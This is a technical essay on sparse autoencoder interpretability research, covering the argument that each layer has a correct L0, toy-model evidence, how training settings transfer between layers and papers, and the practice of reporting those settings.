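In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that each set of activations has a correct L0, which is the average number of true features (concepts the model represents) present in a vector. They argue that an SAE with any other L0 learns wrong directions. The paper first appeared in August 2025, and a revised version appeared at ICML 2026.

An invented example with two features shows why. Feature A has the direction (1, 0) and feature B has the direction (0, 1), each with strength 1 when present. Among 1,000 vectors, 100 contain only A, 100 contain only B, 200 contain both and 600 contain neither. A and B are positively correlated, since independent features this common would occur together in only 90 vectors. The features occur 600 times in total, so the true L0 is 600/1,000, or 0.6. The table compares SAEs with two latents and no biases.

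| Directions of the two latents | Maximum active per vector | L0 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 0.4 | 200 |
| (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.4 | 44 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| (0.8, −0.6) and (0, 1) | 2 | 0.7 | 0 |

The first SAE has the correct directions, but with only one active latent it must leave out A or B whenever both are present, which gives an error of 1 on each of 200 vectors. In the second SAE, the second latent is tilted toward A. On a vector with both features, that latent activates at 1.4 and gives (0.84, 1.12), an error of 0.04. On a vector with B alone, it gives (0.48, 0.64), an error of 0.36. The total is 200 × 0.04 + 100 × 0.36 = 44, less than a quarter of the first SAE's total of 200.

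The improvement in reconstruction makes the latents harder to interpret. The tilted latent adds some of A to vectors that contain only B, and the latent for A is inactive in two thirds of the vectors where A is present. Training that started at the correct directions would move away from them, because tilting the second latent by just 6° lowers the total error from 200 to about 160. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that when an SAE's L0 is below the true L0, the correct SAE is not a local minimum of the expected error.

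In the last row, L0 is slightly too high. To reconstruct A, the SAE activates its first latent at 1.25, which contributes (1, −0.75), and cancels the unwanted −0.75 with its second latent, the one for B. Every reconstruction is perfect, so the correct directions in the third row would not lower the error. But the latent for B activates on every vector that contains A. With an L0 of 0.6, this SAE could no longer reconstruct every vector perfectly.

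### Larger toy models

The experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* begin with five features, two of them active on average, where one feature is correlated with the other four. At an L0 of 2, the SAE recovered all five. At an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four each picked up some of the feature they were correlated with, even though training started at the correct solution. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlations negative, the latents picked up a negative amount instead. They suggest that a latent for French poetry might similarly acquire a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

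A model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11 gave the same pattern. An SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true features restricted to the same L0. On the usual plot of error against L0, the true features would therefore look worse than mixtures of features. In *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a post about the same toy model, an SAE with an L0 of 1 has a lower error than the true features, even though its latents bear almost no relation to them.

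The damage from too high an L0 is less consistent. At an L0 of 18 in the 50-feature model, the SAE still learned many correct latents. In an earlier post, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, an SAE with an L0 of 8 had mostly broken latents when trained on a model with 20 features and a true L0 of 5. Both values are about 60% too high, so the harm from a given excess seems to depend on the data. In the 20-feature model, too low an L0 mainly harmed latents for frequent features, and too high an L0 mainly harmed those for rare ones.

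If L0 changes during training, it also matters whether it starts too high or too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started one SAE at an L0 of 20 and another at 2, then moved both to the correct value of 11. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 never fully recovered. Schedules that begin with many active latents, such as the falling K in *Llama Scope*, are safer in this respect because they approach the final value from above, despite their drawback at low-rank attention outputs.

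It may also be possible to train without knowing the exact L0. In the 20-feature model, training with the sum of a loss at an L0 of 4 and a loss at an L0 of 8 recovered every feature when the second loss had 20 times the weight of the first. With equal weights, some mixing remained. The correct L0 must lie between the two chosen values, and the relative weight is another setting to choose.

### Looking for the correct L0 in real models

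Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the decoder. Latents that share parts of the same features should point in more similar directions. The ICML version measures this with the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder columns:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(d_i,d_j)\right|.$$

In the two-feature example, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is 0 for the correct directions and 0.6 for both wrong pairs. In the 50-feature model, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The indicator therefore detects an L0 that is too low or too high, but a single value isn't enough to tell which. Finding the minimum requires training SAEs at several values of L0.

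The August 2025 version mainly used another measure, based on how strongly activation vectors project onto the decoder columns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared this measure with sparse probing on more than 100 tasks, which test how well a simple classifier can detect a known concept from a few latents.

| Model and layer | SAE design | L0 suggested by the measure and by probing |
|---|---|---|
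| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | BatchTopK | About 200 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK and JumpReLU | About 200–250 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 7 | BatchTopK | About 200 |

These values are close together, which mildly supports using one L0 at different layers, but they cover only two layers of one model and one layer of another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say sweeping every layer would have been too expensive, but they expect other layers to behave similarly.

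They also found that most of the openly available SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100. If the estimates are right, a trainer who chose an L0 of 50 for both layer 5 and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B would use about a quarter of the correct L0 at each. *Gemma Scope* does also offer SAEs with a higher L0.

The estimates are less precise than they look when given as single numbers. At layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the projection measure rises sharply when L0 is low but is almost flat above 200, and its minimum lies somewhere in the flat part. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the bend in the curve as the estimate, partly because probing performance peaks there. The similarity of decoder columns is lowest at a slightly smaller L0, and each of the two measures agrees best with a different version of the probing test.

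A single L0 may not suit even all the latents at one layer. At layer 12, the projections of some latents looked cleaner in a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750 than in one with an L0 of 200, while those of others looked worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and still too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on probing at high L0, possibly because each JumpReLU latent can learn its own threshold. An L0 that is too high may therefore harm a JumpReLU SAE less than a BatchTopK SAE at the same layer.

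### L0 as a free choice

The more common view is that L0 is a matter of preference, because fewer active latents are easier to inspect, while more active latents give a better reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues' smooth trade-off curve fits this view. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), a study of SAEs on a weather-forecasting network, fits it too. It treats the trade-off curve as a set of best available compromises and counts direct control of L0 as an advantage of TopK SAEs. On this view, using the same L0 at every layer is a sensible convention for comparing layers.

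This evidence is about reconstruction and doesn't show whether the latents match the model's features. In the toy models, reconstruction error is misleading when the SAE's L0 is below the true L0. Activations in the toy models are sums of separate linear features. Real activations may not have that structure, so there may be no correct L0 for them.

In the weather study, the sparser SAEs took much longer to revive their dead latents, and some had not finished when training ended. If the low-L0 SAEs in a sweep on a language model are also further from convergence, their poor probing results may partly reflect too little training. Undertraining can't explain the toy result at an L0 of 1.8, where the SAE started with the correct features and moved away from them.

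In an appendix to their Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues separated the L0 used in training from the L0 used in testing. They kept each trained decoder, discarded the encoder, and used a search algorithm to find a few decoder columns that together reconstruct each vector well, so they could test the same directions at any L0 without retraining. For ordinary ReLU SAEs, directions learned at an L0 of around 100 often did better than those learned at around 10, even when the test allowed only 10 latents per vector. At a test L0 of 30, the best ReLU decoder also came from an SAE trained at an L0 of about 100.

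This supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that training at a low L0 gives worse directions, but it doesn't match their explanation. In their toy model, the mixed directions learned at a low L0 reconstruct better than the true ones at that L0. By that explanation, the directions that Rajamanoharan and colleagues' SAEs learned at an L0 of around 10 should have done best when tested at 10, but they did worse than the others.

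The two results may conflict partly because they use different metrics. The appendix reports how much of the language model's loss the reconstruction recovers, while the toy models use squared error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also caution that ordinary ReLU SAEs have many weakly active latents, which inflate L0, so an SAE with a nominal L0 of 100 may depend on far fewer latents for most of its reconstruction. Gated SAEs, whose design largely avoids this, often did best near their training L0, as the toy models would predict. The best Gated decoder, with an L0 of about 20, was comparable to the best ReLU decoder, with an L0 of about 99, so the appendix gives no single training L0 that is best for both designs.

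If directions learned at a high L0 also work at lower values, trainers could use the same high L0 at every layer and choose the final sparsity later. They would then need to replace the encoder with the search algorithm or train a new encoder for the lower L0. The appendix doesn't test whether one training L0 works equally well at different layers.

### Evidence from 2026

Work from 2026 makes it doubtful that the correct L0 is enough to recover the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features in synthetic data, while explaining about 71% of the variance. This result supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's objection to judging SAEs by reconstruction, but it doesn't isolate L0 as the cause. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* argues on theoretical grounds that SAEs generally can't recover all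 the true features unless they are extremely sparse. An SAE with the right L0 might therefore still miss some true features at a layer where many are active together.

*SynthSAEBench* provides a harder test than the small toy models. Its standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so the features overlap, as they are thought to in a language model, whereas those in the main toy experiments are all perpendicular. The dataset's true L0 is known to be 34, so it could show whether the decoder indicators still find the true L0 under these conditions.

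The tests on real models depend on benchmarks that may be noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the measures in SAEBench, a widely used test suite, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. The remaining measures were also noisier across reruns on the same SAE, and worse at distinguishing between SAEs, than researchers had assumed. The sparse probing results in *Sparse but Wrong* come from another benchmark and use three random seeds per L0 in the main plots, but small differences near the peak still deserve caution.

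### Comparing layers, and the cost of a separate search

Part of the disagreement is about what SAEs are for. A commenter on *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* accepted that there is a correct L0 "insofar as our goal is" to extract the model's true features. Someone who uses an SAE to look for spurious correlations in a dataset may care only whether it finds them, and can choose the L0 that works best for that.

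When comparing layers, using the same L0 for each rules out differences in sparsity as an explanation for the results. But if one layer has 40 active features and another has 200, SAEs with an L0 of 50 would mix features heavily only at the second, which would then look less interpretable because of the chosen L0. Repeating the comparison at two or three values of L0 would show whether the ranking of the layers depends on that choice.

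Giving each layer its own L0 avoids this problem but requires the search that a fixed K was meant to remove. According to *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, the only reliable way to find the correct L0 so far is to train SAEs at a range of values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, starting high and lowering it until the projection measure stopped improving. This worked very well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning in language models, because the result depended on the starting L0, the learning rate for L0, the limits on each change and several other new settings.

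## Where papers report this sensitivity, and why it is rarely prominent

Much of the evidence on how well SAE settings transfer comes from appendices, download pages and comments under blog posts. Someone who read only the abstracts would rarely learn that settings tuned at one layer can fail at another.

Nine works from 2024 to 2026 give a rough picture of where researchers report such problems. Five of them are Bloom's release for GPT-2 small, the Gated SAE paper, OpenAI's scaling paper, *Gemma Scope* and *Self-Ablating Transformers*, which uses SAEs to test whether a new way of training small language models makes them easier to interpret. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) proposes designs in which some tokens can have more active latents than others. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*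 (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) looks for visual concepts, such as the body parts of fish, in models trained on images. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) combines several SAEs trained at the same place, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines whether transcoders add anything to the MLP neurons they replace.

| Work | What it reports about settings | Where |
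|---|---|---|
| Bloom, GPT-2 small | λ, the learning rate and the number of tokens will probably need tuning elsewhere | Online release |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Gated SAEs | Dead latents are hard to predict, and some settings from smaller models needed changing | Appendix D |
| Gao and colleagues | The best learning rate at several layers and sites of GPT-2 small | Appendix |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Activation norms vary widely, so the team rescaled the inputs | Data section and a footnote |
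| Ayonrinde | No extensive sweeps | Main text |
| *Self-Ablating Transformers* | A list of settings, without a test of other values | Appendix |
| Beattie and colleagues | Sweeps of the learning rate and λ | Main text and appendix |
| Gadgil and colleagues | Reuse of one learning rate on two larger models | Appendix |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Activation sizes vary between layers, so each layer has its own cut-off for neurons | Footnote |

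None of the eight papers mentions differences between layers or sites in its abstract. OpenAI's abstract comes closest, naming dead latents and the balance between reconstruction and sparsity as obstacles and presenting TopK SAEs as a way to simplify tuning. Researchers in this group seldom stated the sensitivity up front, but the nine works were picked for their relevance, so they can't show how common this is in the field.

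Several entries also record only what the researchers did. For example, Gadgil and colleagues say they reused a learning rate, but don't report how other rates would have performed on the larger models.

### How settings pass from one study to the next

Gadgil and colleagues write in their main text that they swept the settings and chose those that brought the explained variance closest to 90%. In their appendix, they add that they varied the learning rate, the L1 coefficient and the width on gelu-1l, the one-layer model from Nanda's replication, and chose a learning rate of 0.0003. For layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they kept that rate and searched again only for K or λ.

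There are good arguments for this choice. All three SAEs had about 16,000 latents, so the learning rate didn't need to change under OpenAI's rule about width. Google DeepMind had also settled on 0.0003 at a different site in gelu-1l, and that rate worked for most Gated SAEs on much larger models.

But the SAE design changed from ReLU to TopK to JumpReLU, and the activation vectors grew from 512 entries to 2,304. For JumpReLU SAEs on the same Gemma model, *Gemma Scope* used a learning rate of 0.00007, less than a quarter of the rate. Its runs were at least five times as long, which may explain the difference, since OpenAI found that lower rates work better when training to convergence.

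The final λ was 0.75 on both gelu-1l and Gemma 2 2B, but this doesn't mean that λ transferred, because it weights an L1 penalty on gelu-1l and an L0 penalty on Gemma 2 2B. For some further tests on Pythia-70M, Gadgil and colleagues took their settings from earlier papers.

Settings also spread through software. *Self-Ablating Transformers* trained its SAEs with the open-source library SAELens, so any setting the paper doesn't list had the library's default value. Most of the listed values match an example in an older version of the library's guide, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*. The paper and the example both use λ = 5 and 16 latents per activation entry, raise λ over the first 5% of training, and lower the learning rate over the last 20%.

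The researchers probably started from this example, though they don't say so, and changed some of the settings. Their learning rate of 0.00001 is a fifth of the rate in the current guide, SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, and they trained on more than three times as many tokens as the example.

The MLP outputs have 1,024 entries in the example and 128 in the self-ablation study. When inputs are scaled to a norm of $\sqrt{n}$, λ = 5 is equivalent to 0.16 at norm 1 in the example and 0.44 in the study. Whether 0.44 is too strong depends on how many concepts are active on each token in the smaller model.

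This matters because the study uses L0 to compare models trained with and without self-ablation. Sweeping λ on both models would show whether the L0 difference remains when the SAEs reconstruct equally well.

A rule can also change when one paper cites another. Ayonrinde tuned learning rates based on a rule credited to OpenAI, that the rate "scales like $\sqrt{n}$", but OpenAI's rule is that it scales like $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents.

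Ayonrinde's SAEs had between 4 and 32 times as many latents as activation entries. If a learning rate of 0.0004 suited the narrowest SAE, OpenAI's rule would give about 0.00014 for the widest. The rule as Ayonrinde wrote it would give about 0.0011, eight times as much. The discrepancy may be only an error in the text, and the code may use the correct rule.

Anthropic's advice to scale activations to a mean norm of $\sqrt{n}$ was meant to make λ comparable between transformers of different sizes. Sam Stevens, a co-author of the study on vision models, gives the same advice in online notes, but the stated goal is for the same K to mean the same thing. That reason doesn't apply to TopK SAEs, whose L0 is K at any scale, though scaling may still help with the learning rate.

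### A study that swept each setting

Beattie and colleagues swept the learning rate and λ for each setting they studied, using a 24-run grid with six values of one and four of the other. They compared six layers in each of three sizes of the vision model DINOv3, so a full grid at every layer would take 432 runs. Such sweeps were feasible partly because each SAE trained on only 100 million activation vectors, a fortieth of the number in the shortest *Gemma Scope* runs.

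Even so, the paper doesn't show how sensitive the results were. Its table of the best SAE at each layer lists the error and L0 but not the learning rate or λ that produced them. A plot of the λ sweep for the final layer shows only the Pareto frontier, the SAEs that no other SAE beat on both sparsity and error. Readers therefore can't tell whether one learning rate would have been enough for every layer.

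Separate sweeps for each layer can also make layers harder to compare. Beattie and colleagues chose the SAE at each layer by how well single latents identified labelled objects, and the chosen SAEs had L0s from 6.5 to 160. They held L0 fixed when comparing reconstruction error, but not when comparing how well the latents matched known concepts, so differences in sparsity may explain part of the improvement they found in later layers.

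### Why the problem gets little attention

The best-documented explanation is that these experiments take a lot of compute. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave this as their reason for not sweeping every layer, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave it as their reason for omitting error bars. Gadgil and colleagues ran their extensive search only on their smallest model, where training one SAE took about 3 hours on one GPU, compared with 11 hours on Gemma 2 2B.

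Compute time doesn't fully explain their choice, however. A 24-run grid on Gemma would have taken about 267 hours. Their slowest method, boosting, trains eight SAEs in turn, each on the error that the previous ones left. One ensemble took 125 hours on Gemma, and they trained five, so the grid would have taken a little longer than two of them. Compute time also explains missing sweeps better than missing disclosures, since saying that there were no extensive sweeps, as Ayonrinde does, takes only a sentence.

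Many studies also use only one layer, so they have little occasion to discuss transfer between layers. Ayonrinde trained at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, and Gadgil and colleagues used one layer of each model. The papers document these choices, which probably explain why they don't discuss other layers, though this explanation is an inference.

Another documented reason this sensitivity is rarely prominent is that some figures, such as those in the Gated SAE paper and the vision study, show only the best runs, so readers don't see the failed ones. Such figures are suitable for comparing the best that two methods can do, and nothing suggests that anyone chose them to hide sensitivity.

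Many failed runs may go unreported because papers have no place for them, but this is conjecture. It has some indirect support, since the Gated SAE tables, which include SAEs with only 3% of their latents alive, are in an appendix, and Nanda described several failed attempts in a blog post. Nobody can say how many runs go unreported, because they leave no record.

Informal publication is easier to document. Anthropic released its default recipe in a monthly update, Bloom's results appeared online with a set of downloadable SAEs, and Conmy wrote of choosing to publish *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* "messily rather than not at all". Without such posts, some of the practical advice might not be public, but a researcher who reads only conference papers can miss it.

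Rescaling may have made the problem less visible. Researchers who rescale every input to the same average size can explain why briefly in a data section, as *Gemma Scope* does. This is also conjecture, and it wouldn't account for papers that don't mention rescaling.

### How an untuned baseline affects a comparison

A baseline with poor settings can make a new method look better than it is, and the effect can be large. The two ReLU SAEs compared earlier at layer 20 of Gemma-7B's residual stream had similar L0s but delta losses of 1.58 and 0.49.

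Suppose a new method has a delta loss of 0.8 at about the same L0. It would harm the model's predictions half as much as the first SAE does, but it would be clearly worse than the second. The risk of a misleading comparison is greatest when researchers tune their own method at the layer they test and copy the baseline's settings from elsewhere.

Shabalin and Piotrowski document a related case, in which the baseline was untrained rather than badly tuned. Earlier work had found that transcoders were better replacements for an MLP block than a small selection of the block's own neurons, both on reconstruction error and on KL, which measures the change in the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same on Gemma 3 4B when they kept only the most active neurons and changed nothing else. The neurons' fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was above 1, which is worse than always predicting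 the mean.

They then trained one linear map to correct the output of the selected neurons. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL than the transcoders, although their FVU was still much higher. The same pattern appeared in other models. The earlier ranking on KL therefore depended on leaving the neurons' output uncorrected.

However, the new comparison may favour the neurons, because the map was trained to lower both KL and FVU, while transcoders are usually trained on reconstruction alone. Finetuning the transcoders on both measures would make the comparison fairer.

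No similar test exists for the other two method papers. Ayonrinde reports better reconstruction than ReLU and TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, but without extensive sweeps it is hard to tell whether the baselines were performing close to their best. Gadgil and colleagues compare an ensemble of up to eight SAEs with a single SAE that has as many latents as the whole ensemble. Under OpenAI's rule, the highest stable learning rate for an SAE eight times as wide is lower by a factor of 2.8, so a rate that suits the small SAEs could put the wide one at a disadvantage.

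Training settings could also affect findings about the language model itself. Shabalin and Piotrowski count the transcoder latents that closely match a single MLP neuron. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the count rises with width to about 14,200 in a transcoder with 256,000 latents, then falls to 11,500 in one with a million, although the model has the same number of neurons in both cases. If both transcoders were trained with the same learning rate, it may have been too high for the wider one, which could explain part of the fall.

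### Advice in SAELens

The current SAELens guide warns that the library's defaults may not be optimal for SAEs on real language models. It recommends finding a published SAE trained with the library, opening its configuration file and using the values "as a starting point". This is convenient, and the file preserves details that papers often leave out. But it records only the values someone used, not whether they tried others or how the results changed. Settings can therefore spread from one project to the next without anyone having tested them at a second layer.

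Copying values between SAE designs is riskier still. The guide's examples use a sparsity coefficient of 5 for ReLU, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, although the same value has different effects under an L1 and an L0 penalty. Its two main JumpReLU examples both use normalised activations, but they have different sparsity losses and bandwidths of 2 and 0.01. Someone who switched the loss but kept the bandwidth would have a value 200 times larger or smaller than the one in the example for that loss.

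The guide does give some advice for when training fails. For JumpReLU SAEs with Google DeepMind's original loss, it suggests training on at least 2 billion tokens. If L0 hasn't begun to fall by the end of training, it suggests raising the bandwidth and possibly the starting threshold.

The guide's clearest warning about differences between layers concerns matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one at a time and stop when the remaining error falls below a threshold. The library doesn't scale this threshold to the size of the activations, so the guide says some models and layers may need a value of 10 or even 50. The warning appears only in the section on matching pursuit SAEs, which the guide recommends mainly to researchers studying new types of SAE.
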